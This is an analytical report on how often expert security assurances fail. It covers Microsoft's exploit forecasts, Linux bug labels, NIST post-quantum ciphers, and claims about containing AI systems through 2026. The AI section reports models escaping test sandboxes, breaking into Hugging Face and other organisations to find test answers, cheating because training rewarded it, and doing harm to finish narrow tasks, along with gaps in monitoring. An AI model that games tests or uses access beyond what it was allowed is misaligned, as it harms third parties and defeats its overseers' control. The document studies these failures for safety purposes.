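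As with the TLS timing leak, defences also affected the record. Manufacturers added TRR, cloud companies already used ECC, and Microsoft built protection into its own processor. The people who called Rowhammer a reliability problem were partly right, because according to the 2025 review even non-malicious programs can now flip bits in special circumstances. Some of the defensive work would therefore have been worthwhile without any attackers.

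The lack of victims does not rescue the assurances about ECC and DDR4, which denied that the attack was possible.

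## How often such claims fail when all of them are counted, 2008 to 2025

The disputes over email, Apache, TLS and Rowhammer can't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember such disputes mainly when the experts lose. Suppose someone searches thirty years of mailing lists and finds ten confident denials that an attack later disproved. That list alone wouldn't reveal the failure rate, which would be one in two if experts made 20 such denials in that time and one in a thousand if they made 10,000.

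The number of denials that held is missing because they leave little trace. When a developer correctly dismisses a bug as harmless, nobody has a reason to quote him. A collection of famous mistakes would include the Apache bulletin's claim about 32-bit Unix but not its correct claim about Apache 2.0.

This selection effect can also make experts look more reliable than they are. Bernstein (2023) points out in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* that a committee that rejects every cipher with a known break will have a perfect record on the day it chooses, even if some of its choices are breakable and fail later.

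A failure rate has to come from a list made before the outcomes were known, with every entry followed up. Such lists exist for Microsoft's forecasts about its own bugs, for bugs in Linux, and for the entries in NIST's post-quantum competition.

### Microsoft's monthly forecasts

In August 2008 Microsoft announced that it would predict which of the bugs it fixed each month would attract exploit code. Reavey explained in *Predicting the Future* that only about 30 percent attracted any in a typical year, although several security companies tried to write exploits every month. Microsoft's engineers would analyse each bug using methods from outside researchers such as Dullien, and partner companies would check the ratings before publication.

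A rating of 1 in this Exploitability Index meant that reliable exploit code was likely within 30 days. A 2 meant that any exploit code would probably work only some of the time, and a 3 meant that working code was unlikely. These claims are unusually easy to score because qualified people made them in advance, in fixed words and with a deadline. They covered routine bugs as well as famous ones.

| Rating | Exploit code within 30 days, October 2008 | Exploit code within 30 days, January to June 2009 |
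|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 9 | 11 of 41 (27%) |
| 2 or 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 46 |

Reavey (2008) wrote in *One Month Analysis* that Microsoft's main aim was to avoid rating any bug too low, and that it had rated none too low in the first month. That was true, but only four of the October bugs had the lowest rating. Even if exploit code appeared for half of all bugs with that rating, the chance of it appearing for none of the four would be about one in sixteen.

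Press reports scored Microsoft's exploit predictions for the two periods by different rules. DV Hardware's *Microsoft exploit predictions were 40% accurate last month* (2008) counted eight of 20 predictions as right, treating a rating of 2 as wrong if no exploit appeared. ITBusiness.ca (2009) counted 57 of 87, or 66 percent, as right for the first half of 2009, treating a rating of 2 as right if no exploit appeared. Under the second rule, Microsoft's first month scores 75 percent, so its accuracy declined slightly rather than improving as the published figures suggest.

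Microsoft's ratings clearly separated the more dangerous bugs from the rest, even though most of the warnings were false alarms. Exploit code appeared for 11 of the 87 bugs, and all 11 were among the 41 that Microsoft had warned about. Someone picking 41 bugs at random would have expected to catch about five, and would have caught all 11 only about once in 9,000 tries. Andrew Storms of the security company nCircle said that 27 percent was "not as good as a coin toss," but that comparison is unfair to Microsoft.

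Microsoft's own defence was weaker. A spokesman told the press that attackers could reliably exploit the other 30 bugs, but that nobody had published the code to do it, and that the index "assesses what's possible." That defence turns a forecast anyone can check after 30 days into the kind of open-ended warning Herley criticised.

### The ratings after 2009

No one appears to have published a count of how accurate the "unlikely" ratings were in later years. Microsoft also changed the index, so ratings from different periods aren't directly comparable. Microsoft's *Exploitability Index Improvements Now Offer Additional Guidance* (2011) introduced separate ratings for the newest version of a product and for older ones, because newer versions had better defences. Of 256 ratings from an eight-month trial, 97 were lower for the newest version or did not apply to it.

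Microsoft's current index again gives one rating for all versions, and its lowest category now means that attackers are unlikely to use working exploit code in real attacks. Microsoft corrects a rating only if new information arrives in the first month, since most customers have decided what to install by then. If criminals started using a bug six months after Microsoft rated it "unlikely", the rating would stay the same, so the published ratings don't show such failures.

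*Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) compared ratings of 1,100 Microsoft vulnerabilities published since 2008 with outside evidence of working exploits within a year of disclosure. At every cutoff between dangerous and safe ratings, at least 55 percent of the bugs rated dangerous had no known exploit. Severity ratings from Red Hat, the Linux company, did no better on 3,030 vulnerabilities. These figures measure false alarms, not how often reassurances failed.

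*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), a study of 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, includes an academic score called the Exploitability Index, which a neural network helps to calculate from each bug's public description. Microsoft's own ratings have the same name, but the study did not test them, so it does not fill the gap.

Koscinski and colleagues tested EPSS, an automated estimate of the chance that attackers will use a bug in the next 30 days. Thirteen of the 600 bugs were in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. EPSS gave nine of those a chance below 10 percent and one a chance above 70 percent, and had no score for the other three. They concluded that EPSS was a poor predictor.

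However, looking only at the exploited bugs brings back the selection effect. EPSS had scored 458 of the 600, probably almost all of them below 10 percent, since its three highest occupied bands held only four bugs. If so, attackers exploited about 2 percent of the low-scored bugs, roughly as forecasts of a few percent would predict. EPSS may therefore have been reasonably well calibrated and still have given no useful warning about those nine.

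### Errors of over-warning

An expert who is afraid of missing an attack can call more bugs dangerous. Storms thought Microsoft did this partly so that nobody could say "I told you so" later. An expert who wrongly calls a bug safe can be blamed, and people may be harmed, whereas a false alarm wastes a little of many people's time and seldom embarrasses anyone.

Microsoft's clean record on low ratings therefore depended partly on its 30 false alarms. If it had moved 20 of the 41 high-rated bugs into the lower categories, and those 20 were typical of the group, about five of them would have attracted exploit code. Its low ratings would then have failed about 5 times in 66, or 8 percent, instead of 0 times in 46. Its engineers would have known just as much about the bugs, so a failure rate for reassurances means little without the matching rate of false alarms.

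Reavey suggested that some of the alarms may have proved false because customers installed the high-rated fixes faster, which made those bugs less attractive to attackers. He was also pleased that exploits had not appeared for every high-rated bug, because some customers had feared that the index would tell attackers where to look. Both points are reasonable, but they let Microsoft count a warning as a success whether or not an exploit followed.

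Real attacks are much rarer than working exploits. Suciu and colleagues found working exploits for about 31 percent of some 103,000 vulnerabilities, but evidence of use against real victims for only about 4 percent. According to Cyentia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*, attackers exploited 21.2 percent of Microsoft's vulnerabilities in a sample from 2016 to 2018, but only 0.8 percent of Apple's and Google's. Someone who knew nothing about security could have predicted that each Apple bug in that sample would go unexploited and been right more than 99 percent of the time. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of exploited vulnerabilities never turn up in more than one organisation in 5,000.

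Too many warnings also make it hard to decide what to fix first. Most of the scoring methods that Koscinski and colleagues compared put over half of the 600 bugs in their top three bands. CVSS, the most widely used, produced so many ties that its "top 20" contained 198 bugs. In 2009 John Pescatore, an analyst at the research company Gartner, advised Microsoft to give fewer bugs a rating of 1 and doubted that anyone looked at the index.

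But a missed danger can do great damage. Suciu and colleagues note that expert advice on which fixes to prioritize initially omitted the Windows bug that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms used in 2017 to infect millions of computers. Accepting dozens of false alarms to avoid one such mistake can be sensible, provided that people still act on the warnings.

### Linux bugs with harmless-looking labels

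Software called syzbot has continuously tested the Linux kernel since 2017 by fuzzing, which means feeding it huge numbers of unusual commands until something goes wrong. By June 2021 it had reported more than 4,000 bugs. It found a new one at least every ten hours, while developers took 51 days on average to fix one, so they had to decide which to fix first.

Developers had little information about each bug beyond an automatic label describing its first symptom, such as reading memory outside the permitted space (an out-of-bounds read). Reading is usually less dangerous than writing, and developers seem to have relied on that. They took an average of 89 days to fix a bug labelled as an out-of-bounds read and 29 days to fix one labelled as an out-of-bounds write.

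The label can mislead because syzbot stops at the first error. Zou, Li and colleagues (2021), in *SyzScope*, built a tool to find what could happen after that. It varied the commands that triggered each bug, searched the code for dangerous operations further on, and checked whether an attacker could reach them. Among more than a thousand bugs labeled low-risk, it found high-risk effects in 183, or more than 15 percent. In 173 cases the bug let an attacker change memory they should not be able to change, and in 42 it let them influence which instructions the kernel ran next.

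One bug in the kernel's handling of network traffic made it read past the end of a list and treat whatever it found there as an address. The address was nearly always invalid, so the kernel crashed a few lines later and the bug looked harmless, much as Apache's had in 2002. But if an attacker first filled the neighbouring memory with his own data, the kernel would find a valid address, write to a place he chose and finally run instructions he chose. Developers took almost four months to fix the bug, and nobody seems to have noticed the danger.

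The 15 percent is something like a failure rate for judging a bug by its first symptom. It does not measure how often experts were wrong, because software wrote the labels and Zou and colleagues decided which of them counted as low-risk. They did not claim that attackers could exploit all 183 bugs, since a full attack would still have to get past the kernel's other defences.

Very few such bugs became working attacks. *SyzBridge* (Zou, Hao and colleagues, 2024) counted about five real exploits that came from syzbot's reports and worked on versions of Linux that people use, such as Ubuntu and Fedora. Even if all five were among the 183 high-risk bugs, that would be less than 3 percent of them. One reason is that tools like SyzScope test the development version of Linux, and a bug there may be unreachable in the versions that companies ship. Another may be that few people tried to exploit most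 of these bugs.

The list of five also leaves out a serious bug on Android phones. Syzbot reported it and Linux developers fixed it within 52 days, but the fix took over a year to reach Android because nobody working on Android knew it mattered for security. Google recognised how serious the bug was only after attackers were found using it.

### NIST's 69 ciphers

The best sample of expert claims comes from NIST's post-quantum competition, for which NIST posted 69 complete entries in 2017. The rules required that breaking any entry take at least as much computation as finding a 128-bit AES key, so every team was making a precise claim about its own entry.

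Bernstein checked all 69 ciphers against the attacks published by 1 November 2023. He called a cipher broken if an attack on its smallest version was known to need less computation than the AES key search. If it was unclear how much computation an attack needed, he counted the cipher as unbroken. He ignored mistakes in the software that came with the ciphers.

EMBLEM counts as broken even though the best attack on it, which takes about 1/128 as much computation as the AES search, is far beyond any existing computer. But Bernstein lists 20 of the 33 breaks as demonstrated attacks, some of which took less than a minute. None of the 33 needs a quantum computer, although the competition was meant to find systems that resist quantum attacks.

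| Group | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|
| All entries | 33 of 69 (48%) |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round, January 2019 | 12 of 48 (25%) |
| Of those 48, selected by NIST for the second round | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Of those 48, left out by NIST | 2 of 20 (10%) |

The first round of public attacks removed 21 weak ciphers, but a quarter of the 48 survivors, including SIKE, failed within the next five years. NIST's experts chose 28 of the survivors after that round, and their choices failed more often than the 20 they rejected. Bernstein calculated that a random choice of 28 would have had less than a 1 percent chance of producing this result, defined as at least ten failures among the 28 and no more than 12 among all 48.

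That calculation makes NIST look worse than the evidence justifies. Given the 12 failures, a random choice of 28 ciphers would include at least ten of them, as NIST's did, about 4 percent of the time. The failures were also not independent, as Bernstein acknowledges. Four of the ten belonged to the rank-based family, and the same paper broke them all. Two more, LEDAkem and LEDApkc, were closely related, and a single attack broke both. If each of these groups counts as one cipher, NIST chose 24 of 44, and six of its choices failed, compared with two of the 20 it rejected. A random choice would do at least that badly nearly one time in five.

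The high failure rate is harder to attribute to chance. If each of those 24 ciphers had a 10 percent chance of failing, six or more would fail only about 3 percent of the time. The data give no good evidence that NIST chose worse than it would have at random, but they do suggest that even ciphers that had survived a year of public attacks and then won NIST's approval were more than 10 percent likely to fail.

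Bernstein offers two possible reasons for the difference between the chosen and the rejected ciphers. NIST may have preferred fast ciphers, which may be less secure on average. Or researchers may have spent more time attacking the ciphers that NIST chose, in which case some of the 18 unbroken rejects are weak but have not been studied enough for anyone to find the weakness.

Bernstein had a stake in the competition. He helped design several of the entries that his count lists as unbroken, including Classic McEliece and SPHINCS+, and he co-wrote attacks on four of the broken ones. He has also gone to court to obtain NIST's records of the competition. But his count is easy to check because he published the evidence for every break. NIST's own list of ciphers broken in the first round includes 18 of his 21, and without the other three his total would still be 30 of 69. His involvement is a better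 reason to be cautious about his explanations of NIST's choices than to doubt his count.

The earlier AES competition gave a similar result. Bernstein had already estimated from its 15 entries that a new cipher had about a one in three chance of being publicly broken within a year. These rates are for new designs under heavy attack, and they don't apply to a cipher such as AES that has survived decades of attack.

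### Comparing the samples

| Claims | What counted as a failure | Time allowed | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ratings of 2 or 3, October 2008 | Public exploit code | 30 days | 0 of 11 |
| Microsoft's ratings of 2 or 3, first half of 2009 | Public exploit code | 30 days | 0 of 46 |
| Low-risk labels on Linux bugs | A high-risk effect, short of a full exploit | No fixed limit | 183 of over 1,000 (more than 15%) |
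| Security claims for all NIST entries | An attack cheaper than an AES-128 key search | About six years | 33 of 69 (48%) |
| The same claims, for NIST's second-round choices | An attack cheaper than an AES-128 key search | Nearly five years | 10 of 28 (36%) |

The failure rates range from zero to almost half, mainly because the claims ruled out different things. Microsoft's engineers were wrong only if someone published attack code within a month. The claims NIST's entrants made about their ciphers had no time limit, and a purely theoretical attack was enough to disprove them.

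The failure rate within a single sample can change greatly with the definition of failure. More than 15 percent of the Linux labels were wrong if failure means a high-risk effect. If it means an exploit on a widely used system, about five of syzbot's more than 4,000 reports led to one, or roughly one in 800. Either rate applies to a new claim only if the claim rules out the same thing, covers as long a period and will face people who try as hard to refute it.

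### What a record without failures can prove

None of Microsoft's 46 low ratings in early 2009 failed, but a failure rate of 5 percent is still quite plausible. If each rating had a 5 percent chance of failing, the chance that all 46 held would be 0.95⁴⁶, or about 9 percent. At a 6.5 percent failure rate, the chance of a perfect record drops just below 5 percent, the level at which statisticians usually reject a possibility.

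The general version is called the rule of three. If each of n claims independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That equals 5 percent when pn is about 3. A record of n cases without a failure is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n. For Microsoft's 46 ratings the limit is 6.5 percent, and adding the 11 from October 2008 lowers it only to 5.3 percent. The true rate could be far lower, but 57 cases are too few to establish that.

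An expert would need about 3,000 similar claims without a failure to show that such claims fail no more than once in a thousand times. At its early 2009 rate, Microsoft would have needed about 33 years to issue that many low ratings. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 claims. An expert can have other grounds for such confidence, such as a proof, but few people in security have a track record long enough to justify it.

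The rule also assumes that failures are discovered and that the cases are independent. Before 2020, the four rank-based ciphers in NIST's second round would have counted as four claims that had held, but then one paper refuted all four. Another 12 of NIST's 28 choices were lattice ciphers, none of which Bernstein counted as broken. If they share an undiscovered weakness, they provide little more evidence than one cipher would, and one success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. An attack that broke all 12 would raise the failures among NIST's choices from 10 to 22.

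## Claims that an AI system can or cannot be contained, up to December 2026

Researchers could count Microsoft's ratings and NIST's ciphers because each involved the same kind of claim, made many times. Claims about containing AI systems are fewer and less precise. They appear in interviews, blog posts and footnotes, and the speakers often mean different things by containment. Some think operators can isolate a dangerous system or switch it off, while others think nobody could contain a sufficiently intelligent one. In 2026, models at several companies escaped their test environments, which settled a few of these claims but left most open.

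### A proof that containment is impossible

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses a mathematical proof to argue that containing a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, is "in principle, impossible." The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the work in 2021.

Their proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that uses the procedure to predict its own behaviour and then does the opposite, for example running for ever if the procedure predicts that it will finish. The prediction would always be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

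Alfonseca and colleagues turn a question about harm into a question about halting:

1. Suppose a checker could examine any program and its input and always tell correctly whether running it would harm people.
2. Take any program, T, and write a second program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and does something harmful once T has finished.
3. The second program harms people if T finishes, and never gets that far if T runs for ever.
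4. The checker's verdict on the second program therefore reveals whether T finishes. That would solve the halting problem for every T, which Turing proved impossible, so there can be no such checker.

They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever it would do harm and lets it run otherwise. Such a strategy needs the checker. They also assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program as part of its work, so a checker for that machine alone would have to do the same impossible task.

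### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single procedure that is right about every program, but it doesn't show that any particular system is beyond control. The same paper's example of "busy beavers" illustrates the difference. A busy beaver is a program of a given size that writes as many marks as possible before it stops. No general procedure can identify these programs. In 2016 the best known program of one small size stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 possible rivals were still unresolved. In 2024 an online group settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, and the record stood. The next size up is far harder, since the record holder in 2016 ran for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps.

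The theorem also applies only to a checker that must never make a mistake in either direction. A checker that rejects every program it can't verify as safe will reject some safe programs, but nothing in mathematics prevents it from rejecting every dangerous one. Google's Native Client worked this way. Rowhammer defeated it by altering code it had already approved, which had nothing to do with the halting problem.

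Finally, the proof assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite amount, so a program must eventually either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, and a checker with enough time could determine which. This helps little in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence restricted so tightly couldn't help with epidemics or climate change. This objection is serious, but it concerns how useful a contained system would be, and the theorem doesn't prove it. They also point out that nobody can prove a phone app will not start a nuclear war, yet people use phones every day and are confident "for all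 practical purposes" that it won't. They admit that computability theory "cannot answer" whether a superintelligence could be safe in the same practical sense.

The title therefore claims more than the proof establishes. No event could refute that claim, which is also true of the open-ended warnings that Herley criticised.

### Test environments that did not hold

AI companies usually test a model's abilities inside a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Several sandboxes failed in 2026.

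On 7 April Anthropic disclosed in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* that an early version of the model had escaped a sandbox. According to *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a simulated user had told the model to try to escape. A researcher found out when the model unexpectedly emailed him while he was in a park.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. They obtained some private data and login details. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had said a day earlier that it paused a different model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

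OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had reached the internet during supposedly sealed tests and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* (2026) reports a fourth incident in September. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that one outside partner had built all four tests.

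*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. Some of the year's incidents, however, were not containment failures. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

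### The off switch

People have long suggested that operators could turn off a dangerous machine. In a 1951 BBC talk, Turing spoke of keeping thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but he introduced the idea with "even if we could", so he did not claim it would work. In a 2016 interview with *Wired*, Barack Obama recommended keeping somebody "close to the power cord", but he was joking and is not a computer scientist. Neither remark counts as an expert's claim that a machine could never avoid being switched off.

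The events of 2026 give the idea some support. OpenAI stopped the tests and deactivated the research model that was mainly responsible. Anthropic halted its security tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Neither company mentioned any difficulty in doing so.

An off switch is of little use to people who don't know they need it, and in these cases the delay came before anyone tried to use one. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The break-in at Hugging Face began around 10 July, but the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests came only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion. Anthropic took about three months to discover its earliest case, and the two affected organisations it could reach had noticed nothing.

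### Had anyone promised that the sandboxes would hold?

The first requirement for an impossibility claim is a dated statement from before the attack. OpenAI's best-known phrase does not meet it, because the company wrote that its tests ran in "a highly isolated environment" only when it announced that the environment had failed.

A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) stated that the company "had tested and validated this sandbox." If so, somebody at OpenAI had judged the sandbox sound before July. OpenAI did not quote or date that judgement, or say which models and escape methods the tests had covered, so outsiders can't tell whether it was correct. The choice of models matters because a sandbox might pass every test with January's models and still be too weak to contain June's.

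The company's decisions are better evidence of what it believed. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to public products, and the monitoring that covered much of its other internal work did not cover these tests. That left only the sandbox to protect everyone else from the models. Anthropic also ran its tests without the usual safeguards, and later wrote that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Like the processor designers who relied on discarded work leaving no trace, both companies risked a great deal on an assumption without publicly stating how sure they were of it.

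*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports an anonymous OpenAI employee's claim that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company and that models had broken out of sandboxes before. OpenAI admits that the leaders who handled an earlier security incident on 5 July did not know the significance of what the other team had seen in May. The assumption that the sandbox would hold had therefore already failed in a small way, but the people relying on it did not know.

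Anthropic made a precise statement in advance, though not to the public. It told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew that this was false. The instruction made matters worse, because the models often mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

### How the companies explained the failures

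OpenAI blamed the models' behaviour, its own missing safeguards and its slow response. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and they seldom gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the models' efforts to get help outside the sandbox centred on those 198. OpenAI later found that running the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems more than 100-fold.

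OpenAI also calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the findings of its investigation to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour, and they could still miss a different kind of escape.

Anthropic's explanation of its incidents changed between July and August. On 30 July it considered them closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model (the harness is the software around the model). On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and two faults in the models. They had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic conceded that it had relied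 largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

Some critics reject the companies' framing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News (*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026) that OpenAI has always told stories about how dangerous its models are, which investors read as stories about how powerful they are. Others argued that the outcome should not have surprised anyone, since people at OpenAI had chosen to turn safeguards off. Both points are good reasons to be cautious about OpenAI's description of the event as "unprecedented". But Hugging Face had detected and reported the break-in before it knew whose models were responsible, so OpenAI is not the only source for the event.

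### Whether an open door tells against the lock

Anthropic distinguished its case from OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw, whereas the Claude models in the July report had gone through "an open path" and, as the company put it in August, had no need to "hack out" of anything. Anthropic's incidents are therefore no evidence that models can break out of a properly sealed sandbox.

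These incidents are evidence against the claim operators usually need to make, that a model is contained, because that claim requires the sandbox to be both strong enough and set up correctly. Anthropic found that six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed had led to a real break-in, or about one in 23,500. Someone who predicted before each run that there would be no break-in would have been right more than 99.99 percent of the time, but three organisations were still broken into. The six runs were not independent, since four of them attacked the same organisation.

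OpenAI's incident is more direct evidence against containment, because its models had to defeat a barrier. It shows that this sandbox failed to hold these models, but doesn't rule out that a better one would have. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit the safety of nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed, because it allowed a connection to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often use an air gap instead, meaning that no cable or radio link joins the protected system to the internet. None of the 2026 incidents involved a model behind an air gap.

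The April case falls between the two. The model got out of a sandbox, but the system card states that the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment" because the model showed no ability to reach Anthropic's internal systems or its own weights, the stored numbers that make up a model and that it would need to run elsewhere. This is correct if containment means keeping the weights inside the company, but if it means keeping the model inside the sandbox, containment had failed by the time the email arrived. Anyone who reports that a model "remained contained" should specify which they mean.

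Anthropic also searched records of recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case in which a model had broken through the company's own sandbox software to reach outside systems it was not meant to reach. It did find that models had made use of misconfigurations, but none of these compromised anything outside. Successes like this tend to get less attention than famous incidents. However, Anthropic did not report how many of the models had tried to escape, so the result may reflect a lack of attempts rather than the strength of the sandbox.

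### Grading the claims

After the July incidents, several people commented on whether containment can work at all. The OpenAI employee told Booth that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, more cautiously, wanted people to prepare for a world in which "even best practices aren't really good enough." *How scary is Claude Mythos?* bases such fears on the fact that sandboxes are themselves software, with undiscovered flaws that a model may be better than any human at finding. Anthropic, by contrast, expressed "cautious optimism" that tighter controls and better training could overcome such risks.

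| Claim | How it does on the test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues, 2016: no procedure can tell for every program whether it will do harm | Exact, with its assumptions stated | Proved |
| The same paper's title: a superintelligence cannot be contained | Dated and from qualified people, but no observation could refute it | Open |
| Anthropic's instructions to models, from April 2026: there is no internet access | Exact and made in advance, but not to the public | False when made |
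| Anthropic, April 2026: the incident does not show a full escape | Exact, but made after the event | Correct on a narrow definition |
| OpenAI, July 2026: the environment was highly isolated | Made after the failure, with no measure of "highly" | Cannot be scored as a forecast |
| OpenAI employee, July 2026: nobody can patch everything | Anonymous, with no time limit | Open |
| Anthropic, July 2026: people can overcome this type of risk | Hedged, with no deadline | Open |

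Only the theorem and the instruction about internet access have clear results that don't depend on the definitions chosen, and neither is a forecast of whether a sandbox will hold. Sandbox designers could easily make such forecasts, for example that a named model with a stated amount of computing will not get out within a thousand attempts. If OpenAI's validation included a forecast like this, publishing it would show whether the testers misjudged the sandbox or the models.

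### Eight months of stronger attackers

Any such forecast would have needed frequent revision in 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had built. That network was small and weakly defended, and the institute then built harder ones. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest.

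The new network, called Zero Energy, had stronger defences and no weaknesses planted for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
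| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but a model with a true success rate of only 80 percent would do so about 7 percent of the time, so Astra may be less reliable than its record. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is still too large to be luck. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He gave no date or probability, so the expectation can't be scored precisely, but it came from people who build such tests for a living, and the first models they tried on the network after Sol got through it.

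The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. No one can calculate a rate of progress from April to December, because the two networks differed and Mythos Preview's result came from the easier one. Breaking into a company is also a different task from breaking out of a sandbox, although both depend on finding flaws that the defenders have missed.

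GPT-5.6 Sol never got into Zero Energy, but it was one of the models that took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Its failure at Zero Energy should therefore not reassure anyone who has to contain a similar model.

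## What the record implies for confidence in AI containment

Suppose an expert inspects a sandbox and estimates that an AI model has a one in a million chance of escaping during a year of tests. No company appears to have published such a figure, but a company that tests a dangerous model relies on somebody's judgement of how likely the model is to escape, and outsiders need to know how far to trust that judgement.

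In *Probing the Improbable* (2008; published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain why nobody should take such a figure at face value. An estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and when the estimate is tiny, a mistake in the argument is usually far more likely than the event.

### The formula

Let X be an escape, and let A mean that the expert's argument is sound. Then:

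P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The expert's figure of one in a million is P(X|A), although most readers would take it for P(X). The second half of the formula is the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of an escape in that case. An expert can allow for errors in parts of an argument, for example by proving the same point in two ways, but not for the possibility that the whole argument is wrong. Calling an escape impossible sets P(X|A) to zero but doesn't change the second half.

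Ord and colleagues divide mistakes into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet, which was a mistake of theory. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the theory but left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Computer security has had all three kinds. Processor designers wrongly believed that discarded work left no trace (theory), Apache's developers assumed that a length would stay fixed while the computer copied data (model), and one of Amazon's repairs to s2n allowed for 8 bytes where 9 were needed (calculation).

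### Two particle colliders

Before the RHIC collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, some people feared it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

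After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a mistake in the reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival would look the same to them even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using a model of when planets form, and the reassuring conclusion still held because they put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

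The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, was that it would create black holes. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments for its safety, each of which mattered only if the one before it failed. First, tiny black holes should evaporate at once. Second, any that didn't should keep their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have shown whether they were dangerous. Third, any stable, uncharged black holes that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

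Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and gave no number. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument can support a figure that small, because the chance that the argument contains a mistake is vastly larger.

Ord and colleagues admired the three-part structure but did not think it was enough. If society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives, then with 6.5 billion people on Earth, the risk of destroying the planet would have to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being wrong, the chance of disaster if it was wrong would have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had given a reason to believe it was that low. They stressed that these numbers were illustrative.

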